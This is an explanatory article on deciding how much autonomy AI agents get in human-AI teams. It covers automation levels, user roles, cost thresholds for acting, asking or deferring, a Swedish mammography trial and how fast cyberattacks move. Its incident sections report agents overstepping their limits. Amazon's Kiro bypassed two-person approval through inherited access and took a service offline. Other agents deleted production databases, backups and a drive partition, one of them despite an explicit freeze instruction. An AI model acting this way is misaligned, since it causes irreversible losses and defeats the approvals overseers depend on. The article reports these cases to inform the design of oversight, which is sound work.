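# How much autonomy to give an AI agent in a human-AI team

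## What autonomy means in a team of people and AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing settings. When a person works with one, somebody has to decide which actions the agent takes alone, which it proposes first and which it leaves to the person. Engineers faced the same decision decades ago with remotely controlled vehicles and aircraft, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from that work.

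In a hypothetical example, a company's security agent finds signs one night that somebody has broken into a server. The agent can isolate the server (cut it off from the network), propose isolation to the analyst on duty, ask the analyst a question, such as whether a colleague is doing maintenance on that machine, or do nothing. Isolation stops an intruder from copying data or moving on to other machines, but it also stops the server's legitimate work, and the signs may have an innocent cause. The best choice depends on how likely the break-in is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

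### Capability, authority and autonomy

Researchers and companies do not agree on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that the word covers systems that call a tool, systems that pursue an objective over many steps and systems that adapt their behavior over time. The paper also compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. Both definitions include some independence, which makes them awkward to use when asking how independent an agent should be. Defining an agent by its tools and actions leaves that question open.

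A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI agents who work on a shared task and depend on each other's actions. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of the research by an expert committee, counts an AI system as a team member if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can function interdependently with the others. It adds that a teammate need not resemble a human (people and animals make good teams), and that calling an AI system a teammate does not mean people give up control, because who controls whom depends on the mission or task. In the server case, the analyst depends on the agent because no person can read every log entry on the network, and the agent depends on the analyst because it has no record of maintenance that two administrators agreed on over lunch.

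Autonomy is the extent to which an agent's developers design it to operate without the user's involvement. This definition comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), whose main claim is that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability. Capability is what an agent can do in a test, regardless of what its rules allow in practice. The two often rise together, since people tend to trust a better agent with more, but they don't have to. The paper describes an agent that has high capability but low autonomy because it performs well on benchmarks yet must consult its user before each action. It also describes an agent with very low capability and almost complete autonomy, whose only tool is a calculator and which runs continuously in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums with nobody watching.

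Authority is what an agent may do, in whose name and within which limits. The security agent might hold credentials that would let it isolate any machine in the company, while company policy lets it isolate only test servers. It acts on those servers without asking anyone, so it has high autonomy there but narrow authority. A second company might let its agent isolate any server, provided that an analyst approves each time, which gives the agent broad authority and little autonomy. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is a real example of narrow authority. As the National Academies describe it, the system takes over the flight controls of a fighter aircraft when it detects an imminent collision with terrain. It doesn't need the pilot's approval to do this, but it takes over only in that specific situation.

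Definitions of autonomy differ. The National Academies glossary describes it in terms of a system's ability to respond to situations that its designers did not program or anticipate, which is close to what Feng and colleagues would call capability. It defines a "level of automation" as the amount of control or authority that people grant to a system for a given task. A highly capable agent that asks before every step could therefore count as autonomous under the glossary's definition but barely autonomous under Feng and colleagues' definition. The latter is more useful for deciding how much to delegate, because a developer or an employer can change an agent's autonomy in that sense without changing its abilities.

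### Ten levels and four stages

In this literature, automation means a machine carrying out a function that a person used to perform. The best-known scale of automation has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how operators and computers could share control of undersea vehicles. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated the levels. The table lists them in paraphrase, with the security agent's behavior at each.

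| Level | What the computer does | What the security agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | Stay out of it; the analyst handles the incident alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | List every available response, including leaving the server alone |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Show the two or three most sensible responses |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Recommend isolation, which the analyst then carries out or ignores |
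| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Isolate the server once the analyst says yes |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Start a countdown and isolate the server unless the analyst stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Isolate the server and send the analyst a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Isolate the server and explain only if the analyst inquires |
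| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Isolate the server and judge for itself whether the analyst should know |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Isolate the server without informing or consulting anyone |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal because it changes what happens when the analyst doesn't respond. Suppose she has gone to get coffee. At level 5 the server stays connected until she comes back, which gives an intruder more time to work. At level 6 the agent takes the server offline, whether or not anybody broke into it. From level 7 upward the agent acts without waiting, and the levels differ mostly in how much the analyst learns afterwards. The scale therefore combines two questions, who decides and who finds out, in a single ranking.

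Parasuraman and colleagues' larger contribution was to divide a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The security agent could be highly automated in the first two stages, collecting logs from every machine around the clock and estimating from them how likely a break-in is, all without human help. It could then stop at level 4 for the choice, recommending isolation and leaving the decision to the analyst. Once she has decided, she might change the network settings herself, or the agent might do it for her. A company could also do the reverse, with an analyst who investigates manually, decides on isolation and gives the agent a long technical procedure to execute. A single level of automation for either system would be a rather meaningless average.

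There are good reasons to set the stages differently. If the agent summarizes the logs badly, the analyst can still notice the mistake, but if it wrongly isolates a server, the server is already down. The stage also affects how well the person can follow events. The National Academies reviewed studies of automation and concluded that people are least likely to be "out of the loop" when AI helps them understand a situation, and most likely when it completes a whole function, from collecting data to acting. Researchers use the term for being slow to notice that an automated system has gone wrong and to work out why.

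Parasuraman and colleagues propose that designers choose the level of automation for each stage by first considering its effects on the person. Their primary criteria are mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next), complacency and the loss of skill. An analyst who has spent a year agreeing with the agent's recommendations may have a light workload but have forgotten how to investigate a server without it. The secondary criteria include the automation's reliability (which a company buying security software would probably consider first), the consequences of wrong decisions and actions, and how easily the system fits with others. This order implies that a designer cannot choose the right level from the agent's test scores alone, because the same agent may suit a team that still practices its own investigations and harm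 one that has stopped.

Researchers have argued for years about whether scales like this are any good. According to the National Academies, critics regard them as scientifically ungrounded, and object that they fix the division of labor in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Two defenders, David Kaber and Mica Endsley, reply that the levels give the vague term "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, that a level can change during the work, and that designers have to make these decisions whether or not they use the scale. The defense seems right where the levels are used for description, but even Kaber doubts their use for prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to him, agree that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, that there is a "frustrating discrepancy" between what the models predict and what happens in real life, and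 that the outcome probably depends on more than how the operator processes information. Knowing that an agent is at level 5 therefore tells you who has to trigger an action, but much less about whether that person will do so wisely.

### Five roles for the user

The ten levels describe a single decision well, but an agent built on a large language model may make hundreds of small decisions during one assignment, including decisions about what the assignment requires. Feng and colleagues therefore focus on the user's role while the agent works. They vary only that role, keeping the agent's model, tools and computer the same. In each case, they ask the agent to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

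As an *operator*, the user plans and drives the work. The agent suggests search terms, summarizes reports on request and completes lines of code, and it acts only when the user invokes it or approves the action. As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent. In the example, the user hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis, and the two work in parallel. They need a shared view of progress, and the user must be able to take over the agent's part at any time.

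A *consultant* has less direct control. The agent plans and carries out most of the work and asks the user for expertise and preferences, such as which area of the literature to examine more closely. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take over the work or edit it directly. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve alone, such as a missing password, or needs permission for a consequential action. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the agent may ask a consultant what the final report should look like, but with an approver it picks a format and asks for a yes or no.

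An *observer* can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues suggest that the risks of this arrangement may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think it may be justified where user intervention demonstrably makes the result worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment and cannot affect the outside world. In June 2025, they matched Microsoft Copilot with the operator role, Google's Gemini Deep Research with the consultant role and the software engineering agent Devin with the approver role. They matched Voyager and The AI Scientist (an agent for automated scientific discovery) with the observer role.

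Unlike the ten levels, these roles take into account what the person knows and the agent does not. On the older scale, the computer supplies options, suggestions and notifications, and the person supplies a choice, an approval or a veto. That scale has no level for a security agent that asks an analyst whether anybody is doing maintenance on the server, whereas under the five roles the analyst is a consultant. The roles also separate situations that share a level on the older scale. An operator and an approver may both click "yes" before the agent acts, which is level 5 in either case. But the operator has planned the work and knows where this step fits, while the approver is looking at one step in a plan that the agent drew up, possibly hours after last thinking about it.

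The five roles lose some detail. None of them corresponds neatly to the countdown at level 6, where the agent acts unless the user objects. An observer always has logs to read, so the roles don't capture the differences between levels 7 and 10. The approver role is also very broad, because the job depends on which actions need approval. An analyst who approves every change to the network is an approver, and so is one who approves only the isolation of the payroll server. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may struggle to determine which of its actions are consequential. Assigning a single role for the whole agent has the same problem as assigning a single level, because the analyst may well be an observer while the security agent gathers logs and an approver when it proposes isolating a server.

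Another difficulty is that the test Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy does not fit their own definition well. They need a test because they want outside bodies to issue certificates that cap an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it falls short of a required score, a user gives it more help in each round, starting with simple approvals, until it reaches that score. The kind of help it needed determines its level. A weak agent that its developers have set to run unattended might fail the tasks alone and receive a low autonomy rating, although nobody supervises it in deployment. The test would usefully detect how much help an agent needs, but that is closer to a measure of capability than of how its developers designed it to operate.

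### In the loop and on the loop

Public discussion of AI oversight relies mostly on two phrases. One of them, "human in the loop", usually means that the agent cannot act until a person has done something. The phrase covers levels 2 to 5, from an analyst who weighs every possible response to one who glances at a recommendation and clicks yes. It also covers operators, collaborators and approvers. A company can truthfully claim a human in the loop in all of these cases, so the claim is almost no evidence of whether the human's judgment affects the result.

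"Human on the loop" is even less clear. People often use it loosely to mean a supervisor who watches the agent and can step in before it does damage. The National Academies' definition gives the supervisor much less control. It refers to people overseeing a highly automated system that works too fast, or handles too much, for a human to keep up. They aren't expected to catch an error before it happens, although they may be able to switch the system off or change how it behaves from then on. The committee gives cybersecurity as an example of a field where an AI system may have to act on its own because time is short.

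Both meanings could apply to the analyst and the server. If the agent shows her a countdown before it isolates the server, she can prevent a mistaken isolation, provided she is at her desk and understands the alert in time. If it only messages her afterwards, all she can do is reconnect the server and deal with whatever the interruption caused. A company would need more than a phrase to distinguish these arrangements. It could write, for example, that the agent gathers and analyses logs unprompted, recommends isolation to the analyst on duty, carries it out if she approves, and leaves the server connected if she does not answer.

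## The cost of a wrong choice

A company that tells its security agent to leave a server connected when nobody answers risks a longer break-in to avoid needless outages. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### What makes a mistake expensive

When people consider a wrong choice, they usually think first of its severity, meaning how much harm it does and to whom. Isolating a test server by mistake might annoy two developers, while isolating the payroll server on the last day of the month could delay everybody's wages. The agent sends the same network command in both cases, so nobody can judge the severity from the command alone.

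Reversibility is how quickly, easily and completely somebody can undo an action. An analyst can reconnect a server in minutes, but she can't recover the orders it missed while it was offline. Deletions are often harder to undo. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. In one, Google's coding agent Antigravity was clearing the cache of a single project when it deleted an entire drive partition. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. In another, an agent testing what it could do in a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore that person's place.

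Severity and reversibility are easy to confuse. In *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) sort tasks into low, intermediate and high risk, and describe low-risk tasks as those whose negative outcomes are minimal and easily reversible. Many tasks have only one of these properties. An email with a slightly wrong delivery date does little harm, but nobody can unsend it. Stopping a payment system is serious, but the damage may end soon after the system restarts. A company that knows only each task's risk tier can't tell which of its agent's mistakes it could reverse.

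An error also does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed and the more often the agent repeats it. Wang and colleagues describe how the coding agent of Lovable, a service for building applications with AI, wrote a reversed login check that admitted the people it should have blocked. Nobody caught the error before publication, and it ended up in more than 170 applications, one of which exposed 18,697 user records. A person who made the same mistake in one application would have done a small fraction of the damage.

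Failing to act can also do harm, and that harm is harder to notice. People complain within minutes if an agent wrongly isolates a server, but a company may not find out for months that its agent wrongly left an intruder alone, and may never learn that the agent had noticed something. Public incident databases probably miss many of these failures, which rarely make the news. The harm from inaction also usually grows with delay, which the next section covers.

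### The action threshold

Anyone who can estimate the cost of both kinds of mistake can calculate how confident the agent should be before it acts. Let *p* be the probability that acting is right (in the example, that the break-in is real). Let C_wrong action be the extra cost of acting when the agent should have done nothing, and C_missed action the extra cost of doing nothing when it should have acted. Both are measured relative to the best choice in the same situation, so a correct choice has zero extra cost.

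If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_wrong action. If it does nothing, its expected cost is *p* × C_missed action. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × C_wrong action < *p* × C_missed action

and solving for *p* gives the action threshold, the probability above which acting has the lower expected cost:

*p\** = C_wrong action / (C_wrong action + C_missed action)

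If a wrong action and a missed action are equally harmful, the agent should act when the probability that action is needed exceeds one half. If a missed action is nine times as harmful as a wrong one, the agent should act when that probability exceeds 0.1, even though actions taken just above that threshold will usually be mistaken.

In the server example, suppose that the agent puts the probability of a break-in at 0.8 and that doing nothing during a real break-in costs $100,000. The table compares an ordinary server with one that the whole business depends on.

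| | Ordinary server | Critical server |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a break-in | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cost of inaction during a break-in | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of mistaken isolation | $20,000 | $600,000 |
| Action threshold | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Expected cost of isolating | $4,000 | $120,000 |
| Expected cost of leaving it connected | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Isolate | Leave connected |

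The agent and its confidence are the same in both columns, so a company needs to know which servers are involved before it can decide whether its agent is good enough to isolate them alone. When the probability of a break-in is 0.8, isolation has the lower expected cost as long as a mistaken isolation costs less than $400,000, four times the cost of a missed break-in.

Additional evidence is also more valuable for the critical server. If another log entry raised the probability from 0.8 to 0.9, the expected cost would be $60,000 for isolating the critical server and $90,000 for leaving it connected, so the agent should switch to isolating it. The same log entry would not change the decision for the ordinary server, where isolation is better at any probability above 0.17.

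The cost of a missed action includes only the harm that acting would have prevented, so it is easy to overstate. If the intruder had copied every file before the agent noticed, isolation would save much less than $100,000 and the threshold would rise.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Leaving the critical server connected is the cheaper of the two choices, but it still has an expected cost of $80,000. That is a reason to look for a third option, such as asking someone.

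Horvitz added this option to the comparison in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and could open the calendar or draft an appointment. It used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user wanted this help. Its developers had initially trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user or went ahead.

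Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the program acts and whether the user wants help. The threshold for acting is the probability of the user wanting help at which acting and not acting have equal expected value. This is the same threshold as before, written with values instead of costs. The cost of a wrong action is the value of not acting when the user doesn't want help minus the value of acting in that case. The cost of a missed action is the value of acting when the user wants help minus the value of not acting.

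He then adds the value of asking. A question is usually less annoying than unwanted help, but for a user who does want help it is usually a little worse than simply getting it. Asking is therefore often the best choice at middling probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unwanted appointment window causes 10 units of annoyance and a missed chance to help causes 8. If the program can't ask, it should act when the probability *p* that the user wants help is above 10/18, or about 0.56. Suppose also that a question causes 3 units if the user didn't want help and 2 if she did. Asking beats doing nothing when 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* is less than 8*p*, or *p* is above about 0.33. Acting beats asking when 10(1 − *p*) is less than 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or *p* is above about 0.78. The program should ask between those two thresholds. The more annoying a question is, the narrower that range becomes,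 until asking is never worthwhile.

The thresholds also depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A missed chance to help matters more when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut let users enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that anyone who sets a threshold directly is still making an assumption about the values of the outcomes, even if they never write it down.

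LookOut could also do only part of the task. When it couldn't identify the day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and let the user find the day. A wrong guess about the week does little harm, so the program could act on weaker evidence than it would need to fill in an appointment.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help unprompted, extends the comparison to four options: staying silent, asking, assisting (with a suggestion or draft that the user can reject) and acting. It also includes the value of waiting, because an agent that stays silent now may have better evidence in a minute. Both refinements suit the security agent. However, asking the analyst may not settle the matter as asking the user did in LookOut. LookOut's user knew whether she wanted an appointment, but the analyst may not know whether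 anybody has broken into the server.

### Passing the case to a person

An agent can also hand over the whole decision. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify a case. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates his rule as declining when the expected cost of answering is higher than the cost of declining. Suppose a machine sorts letters by reading handwritten postcodes, each misread code costs a dollar, and a clerk can read one for ten cents. The machine should pass a letter to the clerk whenever its chance of misreading the code is above 10%. If the clerk cost more than a dollar a letter, the machine should never pass one on.

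Chow's rule leads to different advice for the two servers. On the ordinary server, the agent's best choice is isolation, with an expected cost of $4,000. Handing the case to the analyst makes sense only if that costs less than $4,000, counting her time, the delay and her own possible mistakes. On the critical server, the agent's best choice still has an expected cost of $80,000, which would justify a much longer investigation. An agent using only the action threshold would leave the critical server connected and do nothing more, but under Chow's rule it would probably wake the analyst.

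In its simplest form, Chow's rule uses a fixed cost of rejection, as if the person receiving the cases handled them all equally well. Learning to defer, a later family of machine-learning methods, drops that assumption. Developers train the system on past cases and people's decisions on them, so that it learns which cases a person is likely to handle better. It hands over a case when the expected cost of the person's errors, plus the cost of her time, is lower than the expected cost of its own errors.

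Low confidence is then no longer enough reason to defer. If the agent is right about 70% of alerts of some obscure kind and analysts are right about 60%, it should keep those alerts even though it is unsure. But suppose it is right about 95% of alerts from machines under maintenance, while analysts, who know the maintenance schedule, are right about 99%. If an error costs $100,000, the agent should defer on these alerts, because those four percentage points are worth $4,000 per alert, far more than a few minutes of an analyst's time. However, the method needs records of how people decided similar cases. A hospital may have years of them, but a company that has just given an agent a new tool has none.

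### A risk score in Swedish breast screening

A large trial in Sweden tested a simple way to match human review to risk. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram there. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. But double reading takes roughly twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI risk score could direct the second radiologist to the examinations most likely to show cancer.

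Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Lång and colleagues report that in earlier studies of Transpara, this top tenth contained 87 to 90% of the cancers detected by screening. The program showed radiologists the score and, for scores of 8 and above, also marked suspicious areas on the image. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the software never cleared a woman by itself.

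In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists with AI support did 44.2% fewer readings than the control group (61,248 compared with 109,692). The radiologists with AI support also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it. Their rate of false positives (women they called back who did not have cancer) was not significantly higher.

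Screening also has to be judged by the cancers it misses, so the trial's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The investigators decided in advance to count AI-supported reading as no worse if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. In the trial's latest publication, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval (0.65 to 1.18) was just below the limit of 1.20. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

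The trial showed that radiologists could do far fewer second readings without a large rise in missed cancers, but it did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "12 per cent fewer" interval cancers with AI support (82 compared with 93), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Lång and colleagues set the 20% limit by judgement, considering both the number of interval cancers and the reading workload.

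The reason for the good results is less clear, because the AI group got two changes at once. The score determined how many radiologists read an image, and the marks helped them read it, so the marks may have contributed more to the extra cancers detected than the allocation of readers did. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* lists other limits: one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, adds that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Some of the extra detections may therefore have been overdiagnoses, which are also harmful mistakes.

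Other medical settings may need a different arrangement. Afroogh and colleagues cite Dai and Singh, who concluded that AI should screen low-risk patients first and give a second opinion on high-risk ones. For patients in between, whose cases were the most uncertain, doctors sometimes did better without AI.

### Two agents with too much access

In MASAI, the worst the software could do was give a radiologist bad advice or leave an image with one reader instead of two. An agent with access to live computer systems can do much more damage, as two incidents collected by Wang and colleagues show.

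In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was working on a bug with access inherited from an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Changes to live systems there normally needed approval from two people, but the engineer's elevated access let the agent bypass this. It chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, which took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. As with the two servers, the harm depended on where the agent acted. Deleting and rebuilding a developer's private test copy might have been a sensible repair.

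The other incident involved the company PocketOS and an agent in Cursor, a programming tool. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. It used an access token issued for managing web domains, but the token also allowed it to delete live data. In about nine seconds the agent deleted the company's production database and all the backups stored at the same level. The harm an agent can do depends on everything its credentials allow, so anybody who judged the possible harm by the task, without checking the token, would have wrongly put it close to zero.

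Wang and colleagues took these accounts from press reports and public databases, which mostly record failures that attracted attention. They acknowledge that their counts do not show how common such failures are. The incidents are good evidence of how much harm a wrong action can do, but they don't help estimate how likely one is.

### Objections to the threshold

An agent that follows the rule needs well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the alerts it rates at 0.8 turn out to be real break-ins. Many systems aren't well calibrated, and the damage depends on how close the probabilities are to the threshold. If the agent reports 0.8 for the ordinary server when the true figure is 0.3, isolation is still the right choice, because 0.3 is well above the threshold of 0.17. If it reports 0.9 for the critical server when the true figure is 0.8, it will wrongly isolate the server,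 at an expected cost of $120,000 instead of $80,000.

Chow's rule has the same weakness. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that it does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of case and reports better results with this method on remote-sensing images. Developers can set such thresholds if they have plenty of past cases, but an agent facing a new kind of attack has few or none.

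A more general remedy is a cautious bound, where the company treats the probability as a range and lets the agent act alone only if acting is cheaper across the whole range. If the true figure could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, the agent can still isolate the ordinary server, but it should refer the decision about the critical server to a person because that server's threshold, 0.86, falls within the range. The company also has to decide what the agent does if nobody responds. Doing nothing is a poor default when failing to act is the more expensive mistake.

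The costs may be even less certain than the probability. Few companies could estimate the cost of a break-in to within a factor of two, and they may not know how to compare a leak of customers' medical records with a morning of lost sales. To apply the rule, however, the company needs only the ratio of the two costs. At a probability of 0.8, it must decide whether a mistaken isolation would be more than four times as bad as a missed break-in, and for many servers the answer is clear without any figures.

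Someone still has to decide whose losses count. Wang and colleagues observe that the person who delegates a task, the person it harms and the person who has to repair the damage are often different people. A company that sets the ratio for its own convenience could easily undercount the harm to its customers. Some harms arguably don't belong in such a trade-off at all, a question covered in the section on accountability.

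Even when the costs are known, a rare disaster can account for most of an action's expected loss without appearing in the records. Suppose an automated cleanup saves $10 of labor each time and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying a database worth $5 million. The expected loss is $500 per run, far more than the $10 saved, so the agent should not do it. Yet there is about a 90% chance that the first 1,000 runs will all go well, leaving the company with $10,000 in savings and an excellent safety record. Irreversible actions may be a small part of an agent's work (one estimate, which a later section examines, is 0.8%), but a single one could still close the business. Afroogh and colleagues suggest keeping people involved in high-risk tasks even where AI does better on average, since they may catch the rare error with serious consequences, though this helps only if they do catch it.

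Another defense is to cap how much an agent can lose before somebody intervenes. In Tang and colleagues' version, the agent first excludes any action that it isn't authorized to take or that exceeds a limit on severe risk, and only then compares the remaining options by their expected value. They also require permission to come from verified consent, so an agent can't infer it from a user's friendly behavior. A cap on the security agent might let it isolate at most two servers an hour and give it no credentials for deleting anything.

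Such limits need to be outside the agent's control. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's production database despite an explicit instruction to freeze all changes. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent weighs a prohibition in its prompt against its other instructions, whereas a real boundary is one it cannot cross.

Small error rates also accumulate over long tasks. If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step and nobody corrects its mistakes, its chance of at least one error in 100 steps is about 63%, assuming the errors are independent. This is a strong reason not to judge an agent by its accuracy on single steps, but not always a reason to stop it from acting. If the security agent isolates 50 ordinary servers at a probability of 0.8, it will be wrong about ten of them, at a cost of $200,000, but it will also prevent about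 $4 million in losses from the other 40. The calculation fails when isolating several servers together costs more than the sum of isolating each one alone. Two servers may each be ordinary because the other can take over its work, so isolating both could stop the whole service. An agent that considers one server at a time would miss this, which is another argument for capping how many it can isolate at once.

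The company can also lower the cost of a mistake by making actions easier to reverse. If it installs a standby machine that takes over whenever the critical server goes offline, a mistaken isolation might cost $20,000 instead of $600,000. The threshold would then fall from 0.86 to 0.17, and the agent could isolate the server on its own even if its judgement had not improved. The company has to arrange this in advance because, as Wang and colleagues point out, people can undo an operation only if it leaves intact whatever they need to reverse it. A backup does little good if the agent's credentials also allow it to delete the backup, as they did at PocketOS.

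## The value of acting quickly

Waiting for a person also has a drawback. In the server example, an intruder can keep copying data while the analyst reads the agent's message.

### What a delay costs

The cost of delay is the extra harm from acting later rather than now. Suppose the damage from a real break-in grows by $2,000 a minute and stops at $100,000 after 50 minutes, when the intruder has copied everything worth taking. If the agent asks the analyst before acting and she takes ten minutes to answer, a real break-in does $20,000 of damage in the meantime. The probability of a break-in is 0.8, so the expected cost of waiting is $16,000, or $1,600 a minute.

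Whether the answer is worth that much depends on what the agent would have done without it. These examples assume that the analyst is always right and that her time costs nothing. On the ordinary server, the agent could isolate the machine immediately at an expected cost of $4,000, so a perfect answer can save at most $4,000, and a wait of 2.5 minutes uses that up. On the critical server, the agent's best choice without her is to leave the machine connected, at an expected cost of $80,000. Waiting ten minutes for the right decision costs $16,000, for a net saving of $64,000. Real reviewers sometimes make mistakes, so their answers are worth a shorter wait.

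People who give speed as a reason for autonomy sometimes mean convenience, which is the time and effort an agent saves its user. A phone call about a break-in at three in the morning is unpleasant, but the call doesn't make the break-in worse. The disturbance is a drawback of asking the user, separate from any harm the delay causes.

Others mean throughput, the number of cases a team can handle in a given period. An agent that sorts through 5,000 old log files overnight has a high throughput, but if nothing gets worse before morning, waiting until then for a person to check the results does no harm. Low throughput causes delays when cases arrive faster than the team can handle them. An analyst who needs ten minutes for each alert can clear six an hour. If eight arrive every hour, 16 are waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift, and the next one will wait two hours and 40 minutes. The company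 could hire a second analyst or let the agent close obviously harmless alerts, without allowing it to isolate a server on its own.

Damage rarely grows as steadily as it does in the example. A pilot flying toward a mountain loses almost nothing by waiting until the last moment when the aircraft can still climb over it, but a second later a crash is unavoidable. An intruder who has been reading a company's email for four months will probably do little extra harm in the next ten minutes.

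### The machine-speed argument

An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, makes the case for letting machines decide. AI can cut the time needed to gather and analyse information to almost nothing, but as long as a person makes the decision, the response as a whole runs at human speed. An attacker who lets a machine decide will then be faster by orders of magnitude. The essay applies this only to certain decisions, and separates reversible actions from irreversible ones. For cyber defense, the argument needs three premises:

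1. Attacks do their damage before a person can respond.
2. The delay costs more than the mistakes a person would prevent.
3. The agent stays reliable under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

If any of them is false, a company could have good reasons to keep the person and accept the delay.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, worked with the Alan Turing Institute on an early study of autonomous cyber defense, which they define as systems that protect networks, respond to intrusions and recover from them without direct human tasking. Such systems could make high-stakes decisions without prior approval, but only within authorized bounds. CSET and the Institute found none in operational use at the time of the study.

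### How fast intruders move

Some attacks are too fast for people to respond in time. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first machine to others on the network. The average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, and the fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes. If the agent raised the alarm promptly, an analyst who responded in ten minutes would be in time for the average intruder but too late for the fastest.

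Criminals often divide the work of a cyberattack, with one group breaking in and another using the access, for instance to install ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the pattern appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations. The time fell because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. The second group therefore has access after 22 seconds, but it may not have done any damage yet.

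Many other intruders are slow. Kutscher reports that the median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is in a network before being detected, rose from 11 days to 14. For espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had infiltrated companies, it was 122 days. The defenders lost weeks before anyone noticed the intruder, and an agent that decided instantly after the first alert would have saved them minutes. CrowdStrike and Mandiant sell protection against fast attacks and take their figures from incidents they saw, so the averages may not apply to other networks.

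Delay can also come from the work that follows a decision. CSET describes HermeticWiper, a program that Russia used to disable Ukrainian computers on the eve of its 2022 invasion. Within hours, engineers had analysed it and published ways to identify it, but it was still disabling computers at least a month later.

According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), 14 technology executives met officials at the Pentagon on April 27, 2026, for a half-day exercise. In the scenario, an enemy in a future Indo-Pacific crisis used AI to launch continuous, adapting attacks on Army networks faster than human defenders could respond. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a seminar in which the executives offered suggestions and the officials asked questions, rather than a detailed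 simulation. Because the scenario assumed that attacks would be too fast for human defenders, the exercise can't be evidence that they are.

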